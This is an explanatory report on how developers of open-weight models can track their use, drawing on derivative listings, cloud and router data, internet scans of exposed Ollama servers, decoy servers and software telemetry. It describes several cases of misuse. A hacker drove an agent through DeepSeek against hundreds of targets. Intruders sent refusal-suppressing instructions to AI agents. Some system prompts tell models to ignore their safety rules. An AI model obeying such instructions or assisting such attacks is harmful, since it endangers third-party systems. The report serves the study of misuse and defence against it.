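Even a strong match between two models' weights may not settle whether one was derived from the other. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927. Unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied having derived its model from Qwen, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat the test. For this reason, Bin Adil and Aamir word their results cautiously, calling a model's weights "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model.

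### What listings reveal about purpose

A family tree shows where a model came from, but a developer must rely mainly on the name and description the uploader gave it to learn what it is for. Researchers have used these names and descriptions to count two kinds of derivative that often worry developers.

Developers usually train their models to refuse certain harmful requests. "Uncensored" models are derivatives whose makers have weakened or removed those refusals, and many makers advertise this in the model's name. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms and the uploads of 15 prolific accounts, then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. It counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. GPT-5 rejected 30 per cent of the search results as irrelevant, but no person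 checked its decisions, so the error rate is unknown.

Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30 per cent of these uploads. Models derived from Chinese models rose from 1 per cent of new uploads in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and have since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. 10a Labs says people choose Qwen because it is widely used. The figures fit that explanation, since Qwen's share of derivatives in general was also growing.

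Removing an original model does little to reduce the supply of copies. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, mostly from other people's models. One of these accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data, but further copies of its models are still available elsewhere, according to 10a Labs.

Other counts differ widely. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj (2025) studied 8,608. The studies cover different periods and define "uncensored" differently, so their counts do not show whether the total rose or fell.

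The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few very popular models raise this average: the tenth most downloaded had more than 2.5 million. Only 16.52 per cent had a "not for all audiences" label, which the study treats as a sign of moderation by Hugging Face. But uploaders can also add this label themselves, according to Hugging Face's documentation, so the figure may partly measure how many chose to warn their users.

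None of this shows what people do with an uncensored model. A novelist may want one to write a violent scene, and a security team may want one that will discuss malware. To learn more about actual use, 10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. GPT-5 classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. The other 75 per cent could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. Of all the applications, 37 per cent were general chatbots and 16 per cent were document-processing tools. The applications reveal more about purpose than the model pages do, but a published application may never have been used.

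Deepfake models are easier to interpret because their names often identify the person they depict. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute studied derivatives of image generators. They first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, and found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total since November 2022. Some depicted people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

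For the second part, they read the names and descriptions of 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open-weight image generators, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 were made to depict identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those targeted women. Finally, they compared their findings with the two sites' rules. They did not generate any images for ethical reasons.

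Uploaders were much less open about sexual purposes. Only 0.2 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude", while 14.5 per cent had the tag "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders avoid explicit labels because of the sites' rules, and they found descriptions that only hinted at sexual content. Counting explicit labels would therefore miss many models that people use to make sexual images. The download figures don't show how many images people made.

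Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. That December, 44.3 per cent of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted identifiable people. The company could have learned this from the names on the public listings, without access to anyone's prompts.

### Derivatives that nobody uploads

People upload models that they want others to find. A hospital that fine-tunes Llama on patient records has good reason to keep the model private, as does a gang that fine-tunes Qwen on successful scam messages. A developer can therefore learn a great deal from public listings about hobbyists, researchers and companies seeking attention, but very little about organisations with something to protect or hide.

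Nobody knows how many derivatives stay private. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues believe that companies and research labs hold many more models than the public hubs do, but give no count. Hawkins and colleagues left out deepfake models that people share in private groups, and 10a Labs did not search private repositories or ModelScope. A model in a private Hugging Face repository is stored on the same servers as the public ones, but the parent model's developer cannot see its page or compare its weights with the parent's. If the owner keeps the file on a company server or a laptop, even Hugging Face has no record of it.

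## Hosted services that run open-weight models

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting service instead of downloading them. The service can log their prompts, as the provider of a closed model would. How much the developer learns about this use depends on who runs the service.

### Four kinds of endpoint

A customer can send a prompt to an open-weight model through:

- the developer's own service, such as DeepSeek's or Alibaba's
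- a cloud partner, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers the model under an agreement with the developer
- an independent host, which downloads the public weights and sells access to the model, and needs no agreement with the developer if the licence allows this
- a router, such as OpenRouter, which gives the customer one account for hundreds of models and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model

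| Endpoint | Who handles the prompt | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Account, prompts and answers, within the limits of its privacy promises |
| Cloud partner | The cloud company | Whatever the agreement provides for, such as usage totals or revenue |
| Independent host | The host | Whatever the host publishes or chooses to share |
| Router | The router, then the company that runs the model | The prompts, if the router forwards them to the developer's own service; otherwise the router's published figures |

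A developer may choose to look at very little even on its own service. IBM publishes the weights of its Granite models and also sells access to them through its watsonx service. In the *IBM Transparency Report*, compiled for a yearly survey by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, IBM states that it does not collect and use watsonx prompts to train Granite. Business customers often want such promises, and a developer that makes them gives up some of what it could have learned.

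When a request goes through a router, the developer may receive the prompt without learning who wrote it. If OpenRouter forwards a request to DeepSeek's servers, DeepSeek can read the text, but the paying account may be OpenRouter's rather than the user's. DeepSeek receives nothing if OpenRouter forwards the request to an independent host instead.

### What Amazon tells model developers

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that lets companies use other developers' models. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Amazon copies each developer's model and software into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates, with one account per developer in each region. The developers cannot enter these accounts, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers. If a bank uses Llama through Bedrock, Amazon knows the bank is a customer, but Meta does not see the bank's prompts.

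An April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described automatic classifiers that Amazon uses to label harmful content in prompts and answers. It said Amazon might share anonymised figures from these classifiers with the models' developers, but never the text. For example, Meta could in principle have learned that the share of Llama requests that were violent had doubled in a month, without learning who sent them or what they asked for.

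That sentence is missing from the October 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* published for its European Sovereign Cloud. Amazon may have stopped sharing the figures or only stopped mentioning them. Under the newer version, when Amazon's classifiers flag a request to most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps it for up to 30 days so that automated systems can examine it further. OpenAI's open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, are exempt. Amazon may therefore have a record of a suspicious request two weeks later if the customer used a closed OpenAI model, but none if the customer used gpt-oss.

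A developer can sometimes persuade a cloud company to change its rules. When Anthropic released its closed model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could use it on Bedrock only if they let Amazon share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that many companies had chosen Bedrock because model developers could not see their data there. By November, Amazon had changed the arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now keeps Fable's prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, because Anthropic requires human review. Amazon does not share customers' content with any model developer "today".

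Anthropic could insist on a review because Amazon cannot offer Claude without Anthropic's consent. The developer of an open-weight model is in a much weaker position. It could add a reporting requirement to its licence, but many licences have none, and a host that dislikes the requirement can offer another developer's model instead.

### Meta's figures from its partners

Cloud companies give developers usage totals. Meta's *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI* (August 2024) included several usage figures, measured in tokens, that Meta could only have got from its partners. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they average about four characters in English.

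Meta knew that Llama's token volume across its major cloud partners more than doubled between May and July 2024, and that it grew tenfold between January and July at some of the largest partners. It also knew that the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, had the most unique users on one partner's service in August. Groq, which runs models on its own specialised chips, said it was giving over 400,000 developers 5 billion free tokens a day with Llama models.

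From these figures, Meta can see which versions people use and how quickly demand is growing, which it can't learn reliably from download counts. But Meta published growth rates without starting points, so readers can't tell whether a tenfold rise ended at 10 billion tokens a month or 10 trillion. It also chose which partners to mention. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the partners told Meta what the prompts were about. Meta's account of what the models were used for came from named customers, such as AT&T and Goldman Sachs, that had agreed to appear in its publicity.

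A developer can also learn about usage through revenue-sharing deals with hosts. According to a court filing in the copyright case Kadrey v. Meta, unredacted in March 2025, Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" of companies that host Llama. To pay a percentage, a host must calculate its earnings from Llama, and Meta presumably sees at least that total. The Daily Star's *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* notes that the filing does not specify which hosts pay. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *Court filing reveals Meta profits from Llama AI amidst copyright lawsuit* (2025), names AWS, Google Cloud and Nvidia, but these may be companies that Meta has listed publicly as hosts.

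Meta has since disclosed very little about what its partners tell it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) added questions about usage data to Stanford's survey, and Meta submitted its own answers about Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* shows that Meta was asked for the top five channels from which it had usage data, including data that another company had collected and passed on. Meta answered "Meta's Family of Apps", meaning its own products. It did not disclose how much people used Llama in each channel, which countries they used it in, or which businesses used it most. It also gave no procedure for reporting misuse.

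Meta may no longer receive the kind of partner data it published in 2024, or it may have left the data out. Its blank answer to the question about business users is weak evidence that it had such data, since it could have earned the point just by stating that it had no access. But companies skip survey questions for many reasons.

### OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens

The largest public study of how people use hosted open-weight models is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that had passed through one router, OpenRouter. Three of the five researchers work at OpenRouter and two at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. More than 5 million developers used the service at the time, according to the study's announcement (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025).

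OpenRouter records the time of each request, the model, the company that ran it, the number of tokens and whether the model used outside tools. The researchers worked from these records and saw no prompts or answers. They took each customer's region from the billing address. Most of their results cover November 2024 to November 2025.

To find out what people used the models for, they relied on labels that OpenRouter had already produced:

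1. OpenRouter took a random sample of about 0.25 per cent of prompts and answers, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount.
2. It passed up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to a Google service that sorts text by subject.
3. It discarded labels in which the Google service had less than 50 per cent confidence.
4. The researchers grouped the remaining labels into broad categories, such as programming, roleplay and translation.

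This protects customers' privacy, but it gives only a rough picture of what the models are used for. By late 2025 the average prompt was more than 6,000 tokens long. A thousand characters of English is about 250 tokens, so the classifier would have read about 4 per cent of such a prompt. In many apps, the opening text is the app maker's standing instructions rather than anything the user typed. Consistent labels were also available only from May 2025.

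Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. Roleplay, which includes interactive stories, conversations with invented characters and adult content, accounted for about 52 per cent of their use. Programming came next, at 15 to 20 per cent. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open-weight models for roleplay because these models often have weaker content filters and are easier to customise.

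The results differ greatly between developers. More than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens often went to roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, while programming made up 40 to 60 per cent of the tokens for Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek had 14.37 trillion tokens over the year and Qwen had 5.59 trillion, although Qwen has far more downloads. Meta's Llama had 3.96 trillion. DeepSeek and Alibaba could learn from these figures how much their models were used on the service and for what, which they could not learn from Hugging Face.

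A router can also track the same customers over time, which a download log cannot do. Some people who had stopped using DeepSeek's models came back a few months later. Aubakirova and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these customers had tried other models and preferred DeepSeek.

The categories are of little use for identifying misuse because they describe a prompt's subject rather than the user's intention. A phishing email could count as business writing, and a malicious program as programming. People who misuse a model also have good reason to refuse the discount, which would keep their prompts out of the sample.

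### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter mainly attracts programmers who want to switch easily between models, and Aubakirova and colleagues describe its users as skewed towards developers. They still call its data representative of how people use language models, because the service is large and more than half of its use comes from outside the United States. But size alone does not make a sample representative, and almost 83 per cent of tokens were in English. The data would not include a hospital that uses Llama through Amazon, or a Chinese company that buys Qwen directly from Alibaba.

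Counting tokens also gives more weight to users with long requests or conversations. A programming request often contains more than 20,000 tokens, as many as 40 exchanges of 500 tokens each, which could come from 40 different people. So the finding that roleplay makes up half of open-weight use doesn't mean that half of users are roleplaying. A fairly small number of enthusiasts with very long conversations, or a few popular apps, could produce the same figure.

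The gap is widest for small models. Models with fewer than 15 billion weights lost share on OpenRouter during the year, while small models make up most downloads on Hugging Face. Aubakirova and colleagues explain that people often run small models on their own machines, where the use is "invisible to any centralized API provider". They acknowledge that total use of these models may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell.

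### When a model's share falls to zero

Lambert and Brand also obtained monthly figures from OpenRouter, which show Llama's share of open-weight tokens falling from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. This does not necessarily mean that people had stopped using Llama through OpenRouter.

OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data only on the ten most used open-weight models each month, so Meta's share of zero means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. If the tenth model had 3 per cent of all open-weight tokens, Meta could have had five models with 2 per cent each, or 10 per cent in total, and its share in this data would still have been zero. Lambert and Brand warn that the method may undercount developers whose use is spread across many models, as Meta's may well have been.

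Llama probably lost a lot of ground, since it had held more than a third of the market and no longer had an entry in the top ten. But the other measures show a much gentler decline. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives on Hugging Face in early 2026. A developer that relied only on the OpenRouter figure might stop worrying about the misuse of models that many people still run.

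Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, shows the opposite problem. By January 2026 it had 27.2 per cent of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, but no comparable number of downloads. Its 309 billion weights help to explain the difference. At 16 bits each, they would take up 618 gigabytes, so few people could run the model at home, while a single host with one copy could serve everybody on OpenRouter.

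Lambert and Brand do not say why use grew so quickly, but free access can cause such a surge. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the mix of purposes for which people used xAI's models changed abruptly in November 2025, when several consumer apps offered one of the models for free. A monthly share can therefore reflect a temporary offer as well as lasting preference.

### An attacker on DeepSeek's own service

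A developer should be able to detect misuse most easily on its own service, but outsiders may still be the ones who make it public. In a case from 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who tried to break into more than 460 targets. For some of the attacks, he used Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer by itself. He sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram, and it used a DeepSeek model to choose its next steps.

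The hacker's agent sent its requests directly to DeepSeek's own endpoint instead of to a copy of the model he ran himself. DeepSeek could therefore have logged every request, including the agent's descriptions of the systems it was trying to enter.

The AI-run attacks that Unit 42 could reconstruct all failed. The hacker did steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems, but he did this largely by hand, in separate operations. The case is therefore much stronger evidence of attempted misuse of DeepSeek than of harm caused by it.

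Unit 42 learned about DeepSeek's role because the agent made a mistake. The hacker told it to share some files, and it started a file server in his home folder instead of a separate one. This left his settings, passwords for AI services, target lists and records of the agent's sessions open to anyone who found the address. He had otherwise been careful, emptying folders after use and telling OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, not to store its conversations on his computer.

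Even with all these files, Unit 42 could not recover the hacker's instructions after the first task in the main session, and he had deleted a list of further targets. DeepSeek's servers may have held some of the missing text. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, the session took place in early May 2026 and Unit 42 published its report on 30 July, so the public learned of the case about 12 weeks later.

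Unit 42 mentions no contact with DeepSeek and no action by DeepSeek against the account. DeepSeek may have noticed the attacks and closed the account without announcing it, or it may not have noticed them. The company has also disclosed little about its practices. It was one of six developers that did not submit a report for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), so the researchers prepared one themselves.

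More is known about OpenAI's response. The hacker had routed Codex's requests to an OpenAI model through another company's proxy, which made him harder to trace. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. It also said that, after repeated attempts and before Unit 42 shared its findings, its systems had flagged and disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. A provider can therefore sometimes catch an attacker from the requests alone, even when it cannot see where they come from.

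The comparison with DeepSeek has limits. OpenAI reported its own success, and DeepSeek has given no account. Unit 42 believes that the hacker chose DeepSeek because it had few safety controls, and that safeguards at the Western companies probably limited what he could do with their models. That seems plausible, but price and convenience may have mattered too. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so he may have needed the proxy just to reach them.

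The hacker's settings also show how one company can see the use of another's model. He had configured Alibaba's coding tool to use Alibaba's Qwen, Z.AI's GLM-5, Moonshot's Kimi and a MiniMax model, all through Alibaba's endpoint. Unit 42 found only two short sessions with this tool. But any request he made to GLM-5 this way would have gone to Alibaba first, and Z.AI would have needed Alibaba's help to learn of it.

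If DeepSeek had closed the hacker's account, he could have opened another, moved to an independent host, or rented a server and run the published weights there. Closing an account on an open-weight developer's own service makes misuse less convenient but may also move it somewhere the developer can no longer see it.

### From hosted use to private use

A developer cannot assume that its hosted traffic is representative of all use, because users choose where to run the model, and their reasons often depend on what they want to do. If 1 per cent of the prompts on the developer's own service are harmful, the share on private machines may be higher or lower.

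Suppose 70 per cent of a model's use is hosted and 1 per cent of hosted prompts are harmful. If the rate is the same on private machines, the overall rate is also 1 per cent. If 10 per cent of private prompts are harmful, the overall rate is 3.7 per cent (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10), and hosted services handle less than a fifth of the harmful prompts. The developer's logs would be the same in both cases. Nobody has measured how much of a major open-weight model's use is private or how much of that private use is harmful.

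The misuse rate on private machines could also be lower than on hosted services. Hospitals, banks and law firms have legitimate reasons to keep their data away from outside companies, and they may account for much more private use than criminals do. A developer therefore doesn't know whether to adjust its hosted figures up or down to account for private use, or by how much.

Not everyone with something to hide runs models on private machines. The hacker in Zhuhai had good reason to avoid DeepSeek's servers but used them anyway, and some malware calls hosted models. Running a very large model privately is expensive and takes some skill. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 336 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. An attacker who wants the best available open-weight model may accept the risk that a host is watching, especially if he has seen no sign that the host acts on what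 it sees.

Hosted data are therefore most informative about very large models, because few users have a practical alternative to a hosted service. Someone who doesn't want a host to log their use of a model with eight billion weights can easily run it on a laptop instead.

Some uses of hosted data do not require a representative sample. One confirmed attack can show that people are trying to use a model for hacking, and the developer can study how the attackers phrase their requests and train its next model to refuse similar ones. The data are much less useful for showing that misuse is rare or falling. If harmful requests to DeepSeek's service halved after the company tightened its checks, the attackers might have given up, or they might have moved to another host or to their own hardware. DeepSeek would need evidence from outside its own service to tell which had happened.

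## Internet scans for self-hosted models

People who run a small model on their own computer leave no record with a hosting service. But some accidentally let anyone on the internet use their copy, and security researchers can find and count these exposed servers. Most counts cover Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's hardware.

### How a private server becomes public

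Ollama runs as a server that receives prompts from a chat window or another program and returns the model's answers. According to Ollama's documentation, the server listens by default at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, on port 11434 (a port is a numbered channel for network traffic). Only programs on the same machine can reach it there, so an internet scan does not find it.

Owners often want to use the model from a second device, such as a laptop that connects to a more powerful desktop. They can allow this by setting the variable OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, which makes the server accept connections from any network. A firewall or home router may still block strangers, but on a rented cloud machine with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can send prompts to the model.

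Ollama doesn't require a password. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), from a service that searches for exposed systems, reports that users have asked for password protection since October 2023. The maintainers tell them to put a separate program in front of Ollama to control access.

Cyera's security advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026) states that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, which contradicts Ollama's documentation. The advisory's claim may be true of some installations in Docker, a system for packaging software, because Ollama's example Docker command opens the port to other machines.

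A scanner finds exposed servers by sending a short request to one internet address after another. It doesn't have to break in, because an open Ollama server identifies itself and, on request, lists its installed models with their sizes and levels of compression.

### The SentinelLABS study

In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, published *Silent Brothers*, a study based on 293 days of such scans. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines with an Ollama server) in 130 countries.

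Most of these hosts were online only some of the time. The researchers saw 36 per cent of them just once, while the 13 per cent (about 23,000) seen more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations. The scans made about 24,700 observations a day on average (7.23 million over 293 days). If they recorded each open server about once a day, roughly 25,000 were open on a typical day, about a seventh of all the hosts found.

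There may also be fewer machines than hosts. Scanners generally recognise a host by its internet address, and many home internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time. A desktop computer that got a new address every week would look like 42 short-lived hosts over the 293 days.

Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The order was the same whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online. Llama had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025, so scans can reveal use that figures from hosted services miss.

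The ranking may misstate each developer's share. Ollama labels every model with a family that describes its design, not who made it. Some of DeepSeek's small R1 models are labeled "qwen2" or "llama" because DeepSeek made them by further training Alibaba's and Meta's models. SentinelLABS appears to use these labels. If so, it counts some DeepSeek models as Alibaba's or Meta's. Many hosts also have several models installed, including 40,694 with both a Llama and a Qwen2 model, and the list of installed models doesn't show which one the owner uses most.

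Over 48 per cent of hosts had a model capable of tool calling, meaning it can ask other software to run code, search files or contact a website. SentinelLABS interprets this as a sign that owners have connected their models to such software. But with Ollama, the program that sends the prompt normally supplies the list of tools and runs them itself, so the number of hosts whose owners use tools could be much lower.

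SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts (about 0.1 per cent of all hosts) with "uncensored" system prompts, standing instructions that tell a model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only the instructions that a server returned with a model's settings, and they looked for standard wording. An owner can also type such instructions into each conversation, or install an uncensored derivative that doesn't need them.

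SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16 or 19 per cent of hosts, depending on the method. For the other hosts, it knows only what kind of network they use, such as a large cloud or a home internet provider, so its conclusion that nearly a fifth of these servers are anonymous understates the problem. A developer that sees a host's address cannot look up the customer, though the provider may be able to.

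### Why the counts differ

In September 2025, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 hosts with Ollama in one day. More than half were in a single Amazon network, where over 70 per cent of hosts offered at least 49 services, while no host at Hetzner, a German cloud company, offered more than 26. Censys suspected that many of the Amazon hosts were decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers, so it removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

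SentinelLABS doesn't mention a similar filter. Any decoys left in its data would most distort the results for the 23,000 persistent hosts, since researchers usually keep decoys online all the time.

Cisco found only 1,139 servers in the same month as Censys. It used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and concentrated on the ports that programs like Ollama normally use. Censys scanned all ports and found over a quarter of its Ollama servers on ports other than the default.

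insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, reported more than 25,000 servers on Shodan in April 2026. The post argues that better indexing by Shodan can't fully explain a 22-fold increase over Cisco's figure. But Censys had already found 21,100 servers by its own method in September 2025, so most of the apparent growth probably does come from differences in how Shodan was searched and what it had indexed.

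The highest counts are harder to check. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports 155,423 Ollama servers and nearly 165,000 services based on 14 other programs, found using FOFA, another search engine for connected devices. The researchers checked a sample of the results by hand. However, FOFA's index may include machines that have since gone offline, and some of the services may be decoys, since Amazon hosted 88,257 of them. Cyera reports about 300,000 Ollama servers but doesn't explain how it got that figure.

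| Source | Date | Method | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | FOFA search | 155,423 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan search, usual ports | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | One-day scan, all ports | 21,100, or about 10,600 without suspected decoys |
| SentinelLABS | Published January 2026 | All hosts seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Continuous scanning | 12,269 |
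| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan search | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Not stated | About 300,000 |

Several of these figures are consistent with 10,000 to 25,000 open servers at any one time, but they don't establish a trend. If decoys made up the same share in April 2026 as in Censys's count, about 12,600 of insecurestack's 25,000 servers would be real. That is close to LeakIX's figure, though LeakIX doesn't say whether it removed decoys.

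### What a scan shows about use

Without help from hosting companies or customers, a developer could use scans to find out which of its models people have installed, including small models and old versions. In April 2026, insecurestack examined 254 exposed servers in the European Union and found Z.AI's glm-4.7-flash among the three most common models.

An installed model may not be in use. Only 8 to 12 per cent of the servers in that sample had a model loaded in memory when insecurestack checked. The others may still have been used regularly, because Ollama by default unloads a model after five minutes without a request. If somebody uses a server for ten minutes every morning, the model is in memory for about 15 minutes a day, and a scan at a random time has roughly a 1 per cent chance of finding it there.

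Scans do not reveal what people ask the models. Ollama doesn't log requests by default, according to LeakIX, so even a server's owner may have no record of them. A flaw in Ollama that Cyera discovered could let an outsider extract other people's messages from a server's memory. Ollama has released a fix, and a developer that used such a flaw to monitor its model would be breaking into strangers' computers.

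Some researchers have instead sent questions to exposed models. Censys asked about 10,600 servers what their purpose was and what instructions they had, and about 1,500 answered at least one question. One reply quoted the Gospel of John, which suggests a religious chatbot, and several others mentioned mental health. But the most common reply to the question about instructions, at 9 per cent, was a standard introduction from DeepSeek-R1, which does not show what the owner uses the model for.

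In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, written for the security company Intruder, Marr sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers, and 31 per cent replied. Some of the replies offered health advice or help with managing cloud systems. Marr decided it would be wrong to explore further. The sample came largely from web addresses with names such as "ai" or "llm", so it probably contains more organisations and fewer home computers than a scan of all addresses would.

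Even the model's name can be misleading. Marr found 518 models on these servers that passed requests on to well-known models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with no copy of the weights on the server. Owners can also rename their models, but Cisco found a few unusual names specific enough to identify the organisation running the server.

The purpose of most servers remains unknown. As insecurestack points out, an outsider cannot tell whether a Llama model on a Hetzner machine is a student's side project or a service that handles customer data for a regulated company.

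Exposed servers are also not a random sample of self-hosted models. Their owners changed a setting and failed to restrict access, which a hospital with a competent IT department or a careful criminal is less likely to do. Ollama is popular with individuals, while companies that serve many users often choose vLLM, and Hou and colleagues found only 6,077 exposed vLLM servers.

Nobody knows what share of private servers are exposed to the internet. If 25,000 are exposed, the total could be 2.5 million (if 1 in 100 is exposed) or 25 million (if 1 in 1,000 is). The share may also differ between models. If a scan finds 5,000 servers running Llama and 5,000 running Qwen, but 2 per cent of Llama servers are exposed and only 1 per cent of Qwen servers are, then Qwen is on twice as many servers as Llama.

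### Decoy servers that record intruders

A decoy server, or honeypot, can record the prompts people send, which a scan cannot do. Security researchers make it look like an ordinary exposed server, leave it open and save whatever strangers send. Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, ran decoys that looked like Ollama and LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to different models. In the spring of 2026, it caught three intruders using the decoys as the language model for hacking or reverse-engineering tools.

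The decoys recorded a great deal because these servers remember nothing between requests. The intruder's program has to send the model's instructions, the conversation so far and the list of available tools every time. A single request can therefore reveal the whole set-up:

- One intruder sent a prompt of 140,000 characters containing the instructions for Strix, an AI agent that searches for security weaknesses, and directed it at a French auction site. Zenity Labs says it blocked the attempt before it was complete.
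- Another checked which models were available and then sent the definitions of 150 hacking tools from a program called HexStrike AI, but named no target.
- A third connected OpenAI's Codex and gave it instructions designed to prevent refusals. Zenity Labs believes the purpose was to work out how websites function internally.

The third intruder's program also accidentally sent a GitHub username. Zenity Labs traced it to an account with several projects but no real name. Zenity Labs did not identify the other two intruders, though it could see their network addresses.

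It also cannot be certain that all three were criminals. Security companies legitimately use tools such as Strix to test sites with the owner's permission. But permission is much less likely when someone is using a stranger's server, and Zenity Labs concluded that the activity went beyond normal research.

Most visitors to decoys do much less. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts across its decoy network. According to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026), decoys run by the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, mainly from people looking for weaknesses and mapping AI systems. Stevens's *How many states are there in the United States?* (2026) describes many requests that all contained the question in the title. Stevens believes the senders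 were looking for open models to use for free.

The test messages that Censys and Marr sent would look much the same in a decoy's log, so totals like these may include harmless research. Scans of exposed servers may also include decoys.

A developer can use the captured prompts to improve its next model's refusals, as it can with attacks on a hosted service. The prompts are weak evidence of which model intruders prefer, because intruders take whatever they find open. They also don't show how the owners of real exposed servers use those servers.

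### What local software reports to its maker

Scans and decoys reveal nothing about a server that is not exposed, but the program that runs the model may still send telemetry to the program's maker. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*, Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, Ollama's documentation and the privacy policy of LM Studio (2026), a desktop app for running models, describe what these programs send.

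| Software | What leaves the machine | Who receives it | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Hardware, cloud provider, model design and settings, then a short report every 10 minutes | The vLLM project | Set VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1 or DO_NOT_TRACK=1, or create a do_not_track file |
| Ollama | Update and model downloads; prompts only for cloud models | Ollama | Set OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1 for cloud features; work offline for the rest |
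| LM Studio | Update checks, model searches and downloads; prompts only for cloud features | LM Studio's maker and its service providers | Don't use cloud features; work offline for the rest |
| Hugging Face libraries | Usage data that differ by library; checks for newer versions of model files | Hugging Face | Set HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1 for usage data, or HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 to stop contact with the hub |

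vLLM sends the most detailed reports about a running model, but they contain no prompts or answers. The example in its documentation gives the model as "OPTForCausalLM", which is the name of a design. An original Llama model and an uncensored derivative with the same design would therefore look alike. vLLM's published code also creates a new random identifier each time the program starts, so the project can't use it to follow one installation from month to month.

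The ten-minute reports let vLLM estimate how long people keep models running. A machine with two GPUs (the processors that run most large models) adds two GPU hours for every hour it keeps a model running, even if nobody sends a prompt. vLLM (2025) reported that total GPU hours had grown about tenfold in six months. The figure can cover only users who left telemetry on and whose machines could reach vLLM's server.

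Hugging Face's libraries each have their own rules for reporting usage. TRL, a library for training models further, sends one message each time a user sets up a training run, according to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*. The message includes the GPU model and the design of the model being trained, such as "llama" or "qwen3", but not the name of the model or the training data. Hugging Face could count how often people fine-tune models with Llama's design, including those they never upload, but it couldn't tell what the new models were for. Text Generation Inference, its server for running models, sends usage statistics only when it runs inside Docker, and then sends a signal every 15 minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*.

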